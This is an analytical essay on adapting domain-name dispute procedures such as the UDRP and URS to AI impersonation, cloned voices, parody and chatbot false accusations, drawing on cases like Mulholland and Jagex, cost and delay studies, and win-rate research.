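Most of the important facts in a domain name dispute are in records that neither party controls. A trademark register shows who owns the mark. The domain name is text, so a panelist can compare it with the mark to see whether the mark is recognizable in it. The date the holder acquired the name can decide a case almost by itself. Raheja, in *Implausible Emails and a Two-Letter Domain*, describes a Seattle non-profit that tried to get udistrict.com in 2026. An investor had bought the name in July 2008, nearly five years before the non-profit claimed to have begun using its mark, so he could hardly have had the non-profit in mind.

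Bad faith is often obvious from the website. If a domain name contains a bank's trademark and leads to a copy of the bank's login page, a witness wouldn't add much.

Some facts are known only to the holder, such as whether they had a business plan for the name. Panels therefore ask the complainant for a plausible case that the holder has no right to the name. The holder must then produce evidence of that right or lose the point. A panelist can also visit the website, look up old versions in the Internet Archive or ask the parties for more documents, though such requests are fairly rare.

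The website is the least dependable of these records because the respondent can change it. CircleID's *Capture Before the Letter*, written by the founder of ProofSnap, describes snap-insta.app, which offered an Instagram download tool. After Meta sent the operator a warning letter in December 2024, a TikTok tool replaced the Instagram one. Instagram then filed a complaint but left out its old screenshots by mistake. It won after the panelist agreed to accept them late. The article also looks at 301 WIPO cases from 2025 and finds substantial gaps in what the Internet Archive had saved. The French teacher would likewise need to save the fake video before complaining about it.

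### Where documents fall short

Panels turn away some complaints because the underlying dispute isn't really about the domain name. Raheja, in *Business Divorce Dressed Up as Cybersquatting Ends in RDNH Finding*, reports on a 2026 dispute over chainbridgeestates.com, a name connected with a jointly developed project. The panel decided that the parties were fighting over control of a business, rejected the complaint and found reverse domain name hijacking. Raheja also summarizes a case between two gutter repair companies with similar names, which had discussed a buyout in 2015 and were already in a dispute at the US trademark office. The panelist thought the case raised broader questions of trademark law that he couldn't settle.

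WIPO says complicated or contested facts don't disqualify a case on their own. But a panel that has to work out what two former partners agreed to will probably want to question them.

When a website criticizes somebody, panels consider whether the criticism is sincere or a cover for something else, such as cybersquatting. They don't decide whether it is accurate or defamatory. A critic whose domain name is the trademark alone will often lose, because visitors may think the site belongs to the trademark's owner. Adding "sucks" to the name gives the critic a much better chance.

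This lets panels avoid some arguments about the truth, but WIPO also lists posting false or defamatory content as possible evidence of bad faith. A panel probably can't rely on a statement being false without deciding that it is false. This problem is easy to miss when the respondent doesn't reply.

### The Mulholland case

Freelance journalist Paul Mulholland began investigating a New Jersey pornography studio in 2021. His July 2023 article alleged that the studio injured performers and ignored them when they withdrew consent. In the Forum case *Paul Mulholland v. Tony Castro*, he complained that people connected with the studio had put up websites under his name to damage his credibility and discourage sources from talking to him.

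Somebody had registered five of the domain names, including paulmulholland.com, on 23 April 2022, while Mulholland was still working on the article. Three more followed in 2025. One of these, paulm989medium.com, was the address of his page on the publishing site Medium with one dot missing. According to Domain Name Wire, the websites questioned whether he was really a journalist and alleged that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Mulholland said he was there to cover it.

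He filed his complaint on 16 January 2026. The respondent had until 17 February to answer and didn't. The next day, Forum appointed a single panelist, Alan Limbury. Limbury ordered the transfer of all eight names on 25 February, 40 days after the complaint was filed.

Mulholland had not relied on a registered trademark, so Limbury first had to decide whether his name qualified as an unregistered one. Domain Name Wire's writer had told Mulholland that he would probably lose on this point. According to WIPO's new guide, writing an article or giving a speech is unlikely to be enough. But Limbury found that Mulholland had acquired rights in his name through extensive use in journalism since 2017. He cited a 2002 case about the novelist Michael Crichton.

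Limbury had only one side's documents and decided the rest on Mulholland's undisputed account. He described the websites as defamatory and relied on this in finding bad faith, without examining whether their allegations were true. He may well have reached the right result, but nobody tested the competing accounts of what Mulholland was doing at the Capitol, and the respondent never made the free speech arguments that Domain Name Wire had expected.

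After Mulholland won the eight domain names, he told Domain Name Wire that people associated with the studio had registered new ones containing his middle initial, E, and put the websites back up there. He had won no damages and no order against publishing the same material elsewhere. He could file another complaint, but the studio's associates could presumably buy more names, so he would have to go to court to stop them for good.

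In an earlier case with a similar grievance, WIPO's *Steven G Papermaster alias Steve Papermaster v. Mark Smith, Mark Smith* (2024), a Texas technology entrepreneur complained about a website at stevenpapermaster.com that called him a "conman" and a "fraudster". The panelist accepted that he had a reputation but not that he used his name as a brand. His main evidence included two TEDx talks, which had roughly 1,200 and 2,100 views on YouTube. The complaint failed on that point, so the panelist never reached the question of bad faith.

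Neither case established whether the accusations were true. Both results depended on whether a man's name had become a kind of trademark, which has little to do with how badly a false accusation would hurt him. An AI procedure could drop the trademark requirement, but it would then have to address the accusations themselves.

### An illustrative test for AI impersonation

The following test is an illustration drawn up here. Nobody has adopted or proposed it. It develops the rough version that the French teacher would have used, and a complainant would have to prove all three parts:

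1. **Likeness:** the material presents a real person's face, voice or name in a way that lets others recognize them.
2. **Permission:** the person didn't consent, and the material doesn't serve a protected purpose such as parody, commentary or news reporting.
3. **Deception:** the respondent used the material to deceive people, or knew that it would probably deceive them and used it anyway.

Three invented cases show how far a panel could get with this test and a file of documents.

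#### A cloned voice selling a product

A company advertises diet pills with a recording in which a popular radio presenter seems to recommend them. She never made the recording.

Likeness is easy to prove if the advertisement mentions her name. Otherwise the panel would have to compare recordings, and the company might argue that it had hired an actor who happened to sound like her. Deception is easier to prove, because the advertisement is valuable mainly if listeners believe she likes the pills.

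The case therefore depends on whether the presenter consented. A panel could borrow the UDRP's method for facts that only the respondent knows. The presenter would sign a statement that she never agreed, and the company would have to produce a license. If it had none, she would win without a hearing. If it produced a contract that she said had expired, the case would resemble the business disputes that UDRP panels send to court.

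#### A political parody

A comedian clones a finance minister's face and voice and posts a video in which the minister appears to sing about how much he loves raising taxes. Viewers recognize the minister, who did not consent.

This case also depends on permission, but the question is whether the video counts as parody. The panel can watch the video, and the minister's testimony wouldn't change whether it is parody. The panel needs good judgment and some knowledge of the country's politics. A panelist in another country might not realize that the lyrics come from one of the minister's real speeches.

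Suppose someone cuts out the music and posts a ten-second clip in which the minister appears to announce a new tax. The comedian still hasn't deceived anyone, but the person who posted the clip probably has. A sensible panel would treat them as separate respondents and remove only the edited version.

#### A chatbot's false accusation

A man asks a chatbot about an accountant he is thinking of hiring and gets the false answer that she was convicted of embezzlement.

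The accountant can prove likeness if the answer gives her name and enough detail to rule out others with the same name. She has trouble proving deception because no user acted in bad faith. The man asked an honest question, and the AI company presumably didn't know what its model would answer.

An accountant whom a chatbot falsely describes as having a criminal conviction could write to the company and argue that it knows about the problem from then on. If the chatbot kept repeating the accusation, the company would be knowingly allowing it. But people with real convictions also have a good reason to send such letters. The company's knowledge matters only if the accusation is false, so the panel has to decide whether it is true. Whether the company needed the accountant's permission depends on the same question, since nobody needs her consent to report a real conviction.

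Documents might be enough to settle a dispute over an alleged criminal conviction. The accountant could supply a certificate from her country's criminal records office, and the company would then have to produce a source or correct the answer. The certificate wouldn't rule out a conviction abroad, but it would be good evidence. If the chatbot had instead accused her of bullying her staff, there would be no register to check, and the panel would need to hear from the staff.

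She would also have to prove what the chatbot wrote. A screenshot is easy to fake, and asking the chatbot the same question the next day may produce a different answer. The company's logs could settle this, but the company may not provide them. The EU's dispute bodies have found, in disputes over suspended accounts, that the party with the records doesn't always hand them over.

Meuwissen's *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence* describes UDRP cases in which domain holders blamed AI for the content of their websites. One had used a tool from the registrar GoDaddy that builds a basic site automatically. The panel still held him responsible because the tool lets the owner edit or reject the content before it goes live. This reasoning would work well against a magazine that prints a chatbot's accusation, but less well against the AI company, which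 doesn't review each answer before a user sees it.

### Exceptions for parody, news and games

Lawmakers have also had trouble deciding which imitations to permit. Supporters and opponents of the NO FAKES bill mostly agree that satire and journalism deserve protection, but they disagree about how much protection a written exception provides.

*The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a letter asking the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill in its current form. Trendacosta argues that an exception won't mean much to someone who has to pay a lawyer to find out whether it applies, and also objects that the bill has no simple counter-notice. The May version does include a counter-notice, but it isn't simple because it must be notarized.

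A panel might make an exception cheaper to use. The comedian could explain the joke in a page or two, without a lawyer, and get a ruling. But he would need some confidence that a different panelist would have ruled the same way.

INTA wants to protect news coverage as long as it isn't false or likely to confuse consumers. This exception should plainly cover a broadcaster that shows part of the French teacher's fake video to warn viewers about the fraud. If a website instead shows the video and reports that the teacher is under investigation, the panel has to find out whether there is an investigation. The condition that news must not be false is reasonable, but it raises the same problem as the accountant's case.

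*The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the bill but argues that its definition of a digital replica is too broad. Players of *The Sims* design their own characters, and a character might look a lot like a real person. ITIF worries that the publisher would avoid lawsuits by limiting what players can design. Games also use digital replicas of actors and athletes, and of ordinary people as background characters.

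The deception part of the illustrative test would protect the *Sims* player, who isn't trying to convince anyone that the character is real. It would also exclude some people with serious complaints. If a studio put an actor's digital double in a film without paying him, but stated in the credits that the double was computer-generated, he might not be able to prove deception and would then have to sue. This is a drawback of keeping the test narrow, although an actor with a claim against a studio is better placed to sue than a teacher with a claim against an anonymous swindler.

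An AI procedure should probably treat parody labels the way UDRP panels treat disclaimers. According to WIPO, a clear disclaimer can support a respondent who otherwise seems to be acting in good faith, but it can't clear one who isn't. Panels may even treat the disclaimer as an admission that visitors could be confused. Accepting a label as conclusive would let a comedian show good faith and spare the panel an argument about humor, but it would also let swindlers protect fake advertisements by adding "parody" in small print.

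### What a winning complainant would get

Remedies for AI harms are harder to carry out and verify than those a UDRP panel can order, which a registrar carries out once and anyone can check.

| Dispute | What a panel could order | How the harm could return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Transfer the name | The loser registers a similar name |
| Cloned voice or face | Remove the clip and close the account | Someone posts a saved or altered copy |
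| Chatbot's false statement | Correct or block the statement | A differently worded question brings it back |

As Mulholland found, even a transfer can leave the original problem unsolved. But he controls the eight names he won, and nobody can use them against him again unless he gives them up. The radio presenter would have no such control, because removing the advertisement wouldn't stop another company from cloning her voice.

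The accountant would have more trouble still, because the AI company has no single stored sentence that it can delete. It could block every answer that mentions her name, but this would also block answers about her professional qualifications and about other people with the same name. A filter for her name together with words like "embezzlement" would block less, but it might miss a question in another language or the claim that she "stole from clients".

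There appear to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how often a chatbot repeats a false claim about a person after the company has corrected it, so nobody can responsibly promise the accountant that a correction will last.

A panel could at least require a company that says it has solved the problem to ask the chatbot the same question many times, because a few clean answers show very little. Suppose the chatbot still makes the accusation in 2% of its answers. If someone asks it about the accountant 50 times, and each answer is independent of the others, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the accusation never appears. It would take about 150 clean answers to bring that chance below 5%.

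The order would therefore have to specify the test's questions, languages and number of attempts. The company would need to repeat the test when it released a new model, because a correction to the old one might not carry over. UDRP panels impose no continuing obligation like this, and someone would have to keep checking compliance after the panel had decided the case.

### Invented precedents and generated evidence

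AI is also changing the documents that UDRP panels receive. A party without a lawyer can now produce a professional-looking complaint or response in seconds, so more respondents may answer. But some of these documents cite cases that don't exist.

Domain Name Wire (2025) reported that a real estate broker representing himself had cited many fictional UDRP decisions in a complaint. The panelist, Robert Badgley, thought that one bad citation might be a slip but that so many called for "something more than a shrug". He found reverse domain name hijacking. According to Meuwissen, Badgley considered AI "the most charitable interpretation" of what had happened. Less than three weeks later, Domain Name Wire (2025) reported another finding of reverse domain name hijacking, in a case where the complainant had also cited some fictional decisions. That panelist was "extremely troubled" by the citations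 but based the finding on the weakness of the complainant's trademark claim.

Respondents also cite sources that don't exist, and a panel may not notice. Jagex, which makes the online game *RuneScape*, filed a complaint in January 2026 against a fan site at grinderscape.org that runs its own version of the game. The respondent's answer quoted a UDRP decision and a passage of WIPO's guide, neither of which existed. Jagex lost, then filed again, this time with WIPO, and pointed to the fake quotations.

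In WIPO's *Jagex Limited v. R.S.H Grinder, GSS*, three panelists agreed that AI had probably invented the quoted material and called the use of fictitious references serious misconduct. But they refused to reopen the case. The first panelist had ruled that RUNESCAPE wasn't recognizable in the domain name, and the two fake quotations were unrelated to that ruling. Both quotations also expressed principles that panels do follow.

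The panelists also noticed that the first decision seemed to conflict with a settled principle about newer trademarks. They couldn't correct this, because the UDRP was designed without an appeal. An AI procedure without an appeal would have the same weakness, and its panelists would have no past decisions to check a suspicious citation against.

#### Exhibits made with AI

AI-generated evidence is harder to catch than a fake citation, which anyone can look up. Meuwissen describes a respondent who submitted two business plans for moelisai.com and moelisglobal.com but no evidence of spending, financing or technical work. The panel thought AI had probably written most of the plans and gave them little weight. In another case, the holder of americanairlinesgroup.com said ChatGPT had suggested the name for a group trip. The panelist was not convinced and added that a chatbot's suggestion does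 not give anyone the right to a name.

Panels have accepted some AI-generated material. In a dispute over payshap.com, the complainant submitted search results and a ChatGPT answer, with its prompt, to show what people associated with the term "payshap". The panelist regarded this as the sort of evidence a complainant should provide. Meuwissen advises using such answers to support better evidence. This seems right, because a chatbot can invent an association as easily as it can invent a precedent.

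WIPO added one sentence to its guide saying that when a party uses AI to create arguments or evidence, including the prompts and results may affect the credibility of those arguments or evidence. The sentence doesn't require disclosure or make clear that disclosure helps. In a separate note, which Meuwissen summarizes, WIPO tells panelists that they remain personally responsible for their decisions and warns them about putting confidential case files into AI tools.

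A dispute over mf.com shows how panels can catch false evidence without special technology. The complainant, a food importer, produced emails in which the domain's holder supposedly admitted registering the name in 1994 to hold the company "hostage" and demanded $50 million for it. The holder denied writing them, and Raheja recounts that purchase records showed the holder had bought the name in March 2024, for about $797,000. The panel rejected the emails as unreliable and found reverse domain name hijacking. Nobody alleged that AI had written the emails, but it could easily have done so, and a more careful forger would have avoided contradicting the purchase records.

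According to Zak Muscovitch, general counsel of the Internet Commerce Association, the case also shows that the UDRP doesn't rigorously check that complainants are who they claim to be. In an AI impersonation procedure with the same weakness, somebody could pose as the finance minister and ask for the removal of the comedian's video. A basic identity check would be worth the small delay.

The mf.com panel was lucky to have a purchase record. In many AI disputes, the only comparable record would be the platform's original upload or the AI company's log. A panel that couldn't get those would have to choose between two sets of documents, either of which could be fake.

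### What would settle the question

Researchers could check much of this before any company signed up. They would collect a few hundred complaints about AI impersonation and misattribution, remove the parties' names where possible, and give each file to several experienced panelists, who would separately rule on each part of the test. A batch of ordinary UDRP cases would provide a comparison.

UDRP panels sometimes disagree even when comparing a name with a trademark, which is supposed to be the easy part of a case. Jagex lost a case over battle-scape.com because the panel found the name wasn't confusingly similar to its trademarks, but another panel reached the opposite conclusion about battlescape.io. The evidence in the two cases may have differed.

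The researchers would have to compare the panelists' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. If panelists grant 90% of complaints, two who decided at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, both granting the complaint in 81% of cases and both denying it in 1%. An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be barely better than chance. A useful trial would include plenty of difficult files, especially parodies and statements whose truth was in dispute.

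Panelists can also agree with each other and be wrong, so the test should include some files where the researchers already know the answer because they made the clip, wrote the fake license or checked the criminal record. A second group of panelists could get the same files plus the AI company's logs and a short video hearing. If the extra evidence rarely changed the result, the case for deciding on documents would be strong.

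Written evidence could easily be enough for some types of dispute and not for others. If panelists judged cloned voices in advertisements accurately and consistently but disagreed about parody, a procedure could start with the advertisements and leave a comedian's parody video online until a court had ruled on it.

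## How fast and how cheap the procedure is

Even a correct ruling would do little for the French teacher if it came after everyone had watched the video. The UDRP's rules set short deadlines, but participants often miss them. Adjibi and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured the delays by training a language model to extract dates from 90,153 decisions in English. The model made some mistakes, so they measured each stage only for the dispute providers whose dates it read reliably.

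### Deadlines and delays

| Stage | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar confirms who holds the name | 2 business days | Mostly on time; about 7% late since 2020 |
| Dispute provider appoints a single panelist | 25 days after the case begins | On time in 11.47% of WIPO cases and 51.48% of Forum cases |
| Panelist decides | 14 days | Mostly on time; late decisions took 1 to 31 extra days |
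| Registrar transfers the name | None, but it must wait 10 business days | Median of 24 business days |

WIPO often appointed panelists late, but its median overrun was only seven days. The 25-day limit allows 20 days for the response and five to appoint a panelist. This test is slightly too strict because it leaves out the four extra days that a respondent can request, but four days are too few to explain a typical overrun of a week.

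Adjibi and colleagues attribute the delays to WIPO's workload because months with more new cases also had more late appointments (a correlation of 0.99). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if nearly 90% of appointments are late every month, a month with twice as many cases will have about twice as many late ones even if workload has no effect on speed. Comparing workload with the percentage of late appointments would have been a better test. If workload is the cause, the delays may be getting worse, since GigaLaw reports that UDRP decisions rose more than 16% in the third quarter of 2026.

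Three-person panels took only about a week longer than single panelists. A procedure for AI disputes could therefore use three panelists for a difficult case, such as a parody, without much delay.

### From decision to transfer

Nobody keeps a complete record of when registrars carry out decisions. ICANN requires dispute providers to publish the date, but four of the five told the researchers they don't track it, and the fifth didn't reply.

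Adjibi and colleagues therefore inferred the date from name servers, the computers that tell the rest of the internet where a domain name leads:

1. They collected daily records of the name servers for 29,724 disputed names between October 2020 and December 2024.
2. They noted which name servers each name used when the complainant filed.
3. They treated the first change after the decision as the transfer.
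4. They removed extreme values, which left 25,936 names.

The method is reasonable because 99.45% of the names kept the same name servers throughout the dispute. The researchers separately examined 10,514 names that had moved to companies that manage domains for brand owners, and the median was again 24 business days.

Still, the winner may cause some of the delay. If a company receives a name and doesn't change its settings for a week, the registrar looks a week slower than it was. Commenters also told WIPO and ICA that complainants can delay a transfer. Ten of the 24 business days are a compulsory wait that gives the holder time to go to court.

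Twenty-four business days are about 34 calendar days (24 × 7/5 = 33.6). A case with one panelist who is appointed and decides exactly on the deadline would therefore take:

25 days to appoint + 14 days to decide + 34 days to transfer = 73 days

This is an estimate for a typical case, since it combines two deadlines with a median. It excludes the time before the dispute provider sends the complaint to the respondent. With WIPO's usual seven-day overrun, the total is 80 days.

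#### Malicious names

Adjibi and colleagues found that at least one scanner on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners, had flagged 5,678 of these names as malicious before the panel ordered a transfer. Registrars took longer than the median of 24 business days to transfer 2,751 of them, and some transfers took 80 business days, or about four months.

The paper gives this number as 2,751 in its abstract and its summary of the result, but as 2,791 in its list of contributions. The better figure is 2,751 because it appears in both of those places, but it may still be off by a few dozen, since subtracting the 2,966 faster transfers from 5,678 gives 2,712.

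All three numbers are close to half of 5,678. By definition, half of all transfers take longer than the median, so registrars seem to have handled malicious names at about the same speed as harmless ones. The researchers didn't check whether each name was still causing harm after the decision, and a hosting company may have shut down some of the websites. But the former holders could have kept using names they had already lost.

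An AI procedure could avoid much of this by setting a deadline for carrying out decisions and handling fraud cases first. WIPO and ICA want ICANN to police registrars' delays more firmly and to consider automating transfers.

### A decision on day 39

A platform can remove a video within minutes of a ruling. If it didn't pause to let the user go to court, the teacher would see the video come down on day 39, when the panel decided, instead of day 73. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image.

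The effect of a delay depends on how quickly people lose interest in the video. If, for illustration, the number of new views halves every three days, removing the video after 48 hours would prevent 63% of the views, while removing it on day 39 would prevent about one in 8,000. If new views halved every two weeks instead, removal on day 39 would prevent about one view in seven, and removal on day 73 would prevent less than 3%.

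Other AI harms last longer. A chatbot may repeat its accusation against the accountant to a few people every week for years, and someone running a fake account can find new victims for as long as it is open. Waiting two months for a ruling is unpleasant in those cases, but the ruling would still prevent most of the harm.

Since March 2026, WIPO has offered a faster service for $4,000. It promises a decision within a month, provided that neither party asks for a three-person panel and the registrar replies promptly. WIPO pays the panelist $3,000 instead of the usual $1,000. GigaLaw's founder filed one of the first complaints under the service, and according to GigaLaw's *Reclaim Your Domain; Retake Your Territory*, the service worked. The extra $2,500 gets the complainant a decision about nine days earlier than the normal deadlines allow, or 16 days earlier than with WIPO's typical delay.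 The service can't shorten the respondent's 20 days to reply or the wait for a transfer.

### Who could afford it

Adjibi and colleagues used the dispute providers' fee schedules, including WIPO's standard $1,500 fee, to estimate that complainants without a lawyer paid an average of $1,720 per dispute. Their estimate for complainants with a lawyer was $4,592, which includes a flat $3,000 for legal fees. They didn't have actual bills, so they used the median price at six law firms. They estimated total spending at $393 million, which they consider conservative. Scaling up an older figure from a brand protection company would put the total at about $857 million.

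The UDRP is far cheaper than litigation, at least for a company that would otherwise have sued. The same researchers looked briefly at US court cases under the federal law against cybersquatting and found that legal fees of around $100,000 were common. In one case the court awarded a party $236,752 for its lawyers.

The teacher probably wouldn't have sued. The teacher's alternatives are a free report to the platform or, in the EU, a dispute body that is usually free or cheap. A $1,500 fee with no prospect of damages would discourage many people, and doing without a lawyer may be hard, since about 92% of complainants in the study had one. The heaviest users are mostly large companies. Of the 95 companies that had each filed more than 100 disputes, 64 had appeared on one of *Fortune* magazine's lists of the biggest firms.

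Trademark owners can prevent some disputes cheaply by registering domain names before someone else does. They spent an estimated $95 million on 21,385 cases about names identical to their marks, while registering all those names in advance would have cost about $450,000. A person can't prevent AI impersonation this way, because no one can buy up every possible imitation of a face.

Respondents usually pay no fee, but they may want a lawyer. Adjibi and colleagues put the average cost of a lawyer for a domain holder at $1,950, which is a lot of money for someone like a comedian defending a single joke.

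#### Paying from a common fund

WIPO and ICA recommend considering a subsidy for the UDRP from the registration fees that ICANN already collects. One cent from each registration or renewal would produce about $2 million a year, enough to pay for some 1,300 cases at $1,500 each. *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (Domain Name Wire, 2026) reports 8,476 decisions for 2025, so the subsidy would cover about a sixth of that number.

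There could be far more AI disputes than domain name disputes. Paying WIPO's fee for each of the 12,400 eligible complaints that Appeals Centre Europe received in a year would cost $18.6 million. The largest platforms could afford this, but a small AI company probably couldn't afford many cases.

Very low fees also create a privacy risk. A complainant learns an anonymous holder's identity soon after filing, and one who withdraws before WIPO formally notifies the holder now loses only $100, down from $500. Revera's *WIPO’s new fee structure creates privacy disclosure risk for domain registrants* warns that this makes it cheap to unmask someone. WIPO had a sensible reason for the change, since complainants sometimes discover that the holder is their own licensee or has a good defense. But in an AI procedure, the finance minister could pay $100 to learn who made the parody, then drop the case.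 The dispute provider should keep an anonymous user's identity from the complainant at least until the user has had a chance to respond.

### Uniform Rapid Suspension

ICANN already has a faster and cheaper procedure for the clearest cases. It created the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) in 2013 for the many new domain endings it was about to introduce, such as .app. The steps below come from ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System* (2026), a draft that adds provisions for intergovernmental organizations to the existing procedure:

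1. The trademark owner fills in a form, with up to 500 words of explanation. The dispute provider checks it within two business days and dismisses it if anything is missing.
2. The registry, the company that runs the domain ending, locks the name within 24 hours. The website stays online.
3. The dispute provider notifies the holder within another 24 hours. The holder has 14 days to respond and can ask for up to seven more.
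4. A single examiner reads the file, with a goal of deciding in three business days and a normal limit of five days after the response.
5. If the trademark owner wins, the registry suspends the name immediately.

A suspension can therefore follow about 19 days after the notice, compared with 73 days for a typical UDRP transfer. Skipping the ten-business-day wait saves some of that time. The registry also acts without relying on the registrar.

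In return, the trademark owner must meet a higher standard of proof under the URS. A UDRP complainant must show that its case is more likely true than not, while the URS requires "clear and convincing evidence" and no genuine dispute about any important fact. If there is a real question about bad faith, the examiner must reject the complaint, and the owner can then try the UDRP or a court. The owner also needs a word mark that it has registered and is using, or one that a court or a statute has recognized.

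The remedy is weaker too. The name stays suspended until its registration runs out, and visitors see a page about the URS. The winner can pay to extend the suspension by a year but can't take over the name, so a squatter could eventually register it again.

Trademark owners have made little use of the URS. According to CircleID's *Making a Strategic Decision* (2018), they had filed fewer than 1,000 URS complaints in about five years, compared with around 4,000 UDRP complaints every year. GigaLaw's *URS Fails to Gain Traction (Again) in 2018* counted 161 URS cases that year. In 2022, GigaLaw reported that trademark owners were increasingly turning to the URS but that it "often fails them".

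WIPO and ICA say trademark owners rarely use the URS because it can only suspend names, monitoring suspended names is a burden, the appeals are confusing, and it doesn't cover older endings such as .com. The gap in coverage makes the low numbers hard to interpret, because most disputes are about .com, .net and .org names. Owners might have used the URS far more if it had covered them.

The weak remedy would also matter less for AI impersonation. A company often wants the disputed domain name for itself, but the teacher only wants the fake video gone. The high standard of proof would suit a case where an advertisement uses a cloned voice and the company can't produce a license. It would exclude most parodies and most accusations whose truth is in dispute, and those could go to a slower panel.

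### Speed and a fair hearing

Better administration can save only a limited amount of time. Suppose a dispute provider appointed a panelist as soon as the response deadline passed, the panelist decided in three days and the platform removed the video at once. The respondent would still have 20 days to respond, so the teacher would wait 23 days. Removing the video sooner would require either giving the respondent less time or taking the video down before the panelist decides.

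Holding hearings would slow the procedure. FINRA, which runs arbitration for US investors and stockbrokers, decides some cases on paper and others after a hearing. In the first nine months of 2026, turnaround times were 5.2 months for paper decisions and 16.4 months for regular hearings, according to FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics*. Part of that gap is probably because the cases that get a hearing are harder.

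#### Suspending on silence

In 2009 WIPO proposed suspending a domain name if the respondent didn't reply. The trademark owner would have needed a panel only to get the name transferred. WIPO and ICA include a similar idea among their options for a faster UDRP, in which the suspension would end if the holder responded later. Other options are a short, cheap decision when nobody responds, a fast track for trademarks that squatters target repeatedly, and a special procedure for urgent fraud.

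This would save money in cases against swindlers, who rarely answer. But honest people also miss emails, and WIPO and ICA note that some domain holders don't recognize the notice or are afraid to open its attachments. They want registrars, whom the holders already know, to send a second notice. An AI company or platform could also send one through the user's account.

The URS has two protections for people who miss the notice. An examiner must review the complaint even if nobody responds, and a domain holder who loses by default has six months to file a late response, with another six available on request. Once a holder files a late response, the registry puts the original website back online as soon as it can, while an examiner considers the case afresh. This helps someone who missed the notice because they were in the hospital, but a swindler could also use it to bring a fake shop back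 for a few days. A procedure for AI videos could have a panelist briefly check the late response before the platform restores the video.

#### Removing first and deciding later

Waiting to see whether the user responds still takes two or three weeks. A platform could instead hide the video within 48 hours of a signed complaint and restore it if the panel ruled for the user.

Whether hiding disputed videos for a day is worthwhile depends on how many complaints are justified. If nine out of ten are, hiding ten videos spares nine victims a day of harm and wrongly silences one honest user. This does more good than harm unless a day of wrongful removal is more than nine times as bad as a day of leaving a fake online. If only six in ten complaints are justified, that threshold falls to one and a half times. The share of justified complaints could easily drop if a complaint alone were enough to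 hide a video, because people would start complaining about videos they merely disliked.

Penalties for false complaints would help. The URS bars a trademark owner from filing for a year after two abusive complaints or one deliberate and important falsehood, and permanently after a second such falsehood. But a ban would deter a company with many trademarks to defend more than a politician who needs to hide one video until after an election.

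Even a short suspension could amount to a permanent ban on the parody of the finance minister, since nobody may care about the joke three weeks later. A sensible rule would hide an apparent advertisement or investment scam at once but leave political material online and give a panel a few days to decide. Somebody would still have to sort the complaints, and swindlers would try to make their advertisements look political.

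Allowing appeals needn't delay many cases. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, has its own dispute procedure with an internal appeal. WIPO and ICA report that parties appealed only four of Nominet's 237 decisions in 2024. The URS keeps a suspended name offline during an appeal and leaves the website up if the holder won the original decision, so neither side can appeal just to undo a decision for a few weeks.

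### What a pilot should record

A few platforms could test these choices on real complaints. They would need to record when the victim complained, when the user received notice and responded, when the panel decided and when the video came down. The last date is especially important because UDRP providers don't keep its equivalent. The results should include the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, and should separate defaults from cases where the user responded.

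The platforms would also have to count views before the complaint, between the complaint and the removal, and afterwards on any copies they could find. For complaints that were neither obvious fraud nor political, they could choose at random whether to hide the video immediately or wait for the panel's decision. Comparing the two groups would show how many views early removal prevented and how many days honest users' videos were hidden. Intimate images and other urgent cases would have to stay out of the experiment.

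The pilot should record what each side spent, including on lawyers, and how many people abandoned a complaint when they saw the fee. Charging some complainants nothing and others a small refundable deposit would show whether a deposit discouraged bad complaints or just poorer victims.

The case for hiding videos first would be strong if removal within 48 hours prevented most of the views and panels later reversed few of the removals. If most views of the typical fake came before the victim complained, a faster panel would make little difference, and platforms would do better to spend the money on their own detection of fakes and copies.

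## Whether the procedure favours complainants

Hiding a disputed video before a decision is reasonable only if the panel then treats the comedian as fairly as the finance minister. Critics of the UDRP doubt that its panels treat both sides equally, because complainants nearly always win. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that complainants won 91.87% of cases from 2013 to 2020, and ICANN estimates 93% for the same years.

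A high win rate for complainants can be fair, because WIPO designed the procedure for flagrant cases and few companies will pay $1,500 to bring a hopeless one. Critics therefore make the stronger claims that dispute providers compete for complainants, who choose where to file, and that panels take domain names from people entitled to keep them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because providers could compete on speed alone without changing who wins, and panels could make mistakes even if providers didn't compete.

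### Early studies of win rates

Mueller's *Rough Justice* examined 621 decisions from the UDRP's first seven months, December 1999 to June 2000. At the time, WIPO and Forum had a Canadian competitor, eResolution.

| Dispute provider | Decisions | Complainants lost | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 320 | 18% | 45 days |
| Forum | 252 | 19% | 37 days |
| eResolution | 49 | 49% | 55 days |

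eResolution had the fewest cases even though it generally charged the least. Mueller used a regression, a method for separating the effects of several factors, to see what might explain this. Complainants' losses were the strongest factor, ahead of eResolution's slowness. Between WIPO and Forum, whose loss rates were almost the same, the complainant's country mattered most. Mueller concluded that there was at least some forum shopping, meaning that complainants chose the dispute provider they thought most likely to rule for them. But he had only 49 decisions from eResolution, and he measured how the cases turned out, which complainants couldn't have known when they filed.

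Geist (2001), in *Fair.com?*, reviewed all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001. The dispute provider alone chooses a single panelist, while both parties help choose a panel of three. Complainants won just over 83% of cases before single panelists and 60% before panels of three. Six of the 135 panelists on Forum's list decided 53% of its single-panelist cases and ruled for the complainant 94% of the time. Geist suspected that dispute providers were steering cases to panelists who favored complainants.

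Critics objected that Geist had mixed defaults with contested cases. Respondents who never answer usually lose, and usually before a single panelist, so defaults alone might have produced the gap. In *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse* (2002), he separated the two types of case, using 4,332 decisions. The table shows how often complainants won.

| Type of case | WIPO | Forum | eResolution |
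|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 92% | 98% | 79% |
| Contested | 70% | 69% | 50% |

In contested cases, complainants won 68% of the time before one panelist and 46% before three. That gap of 22 percentage points is almost as large as the 23-point gap in Geist's first study, so defaults can't be the main explanation.

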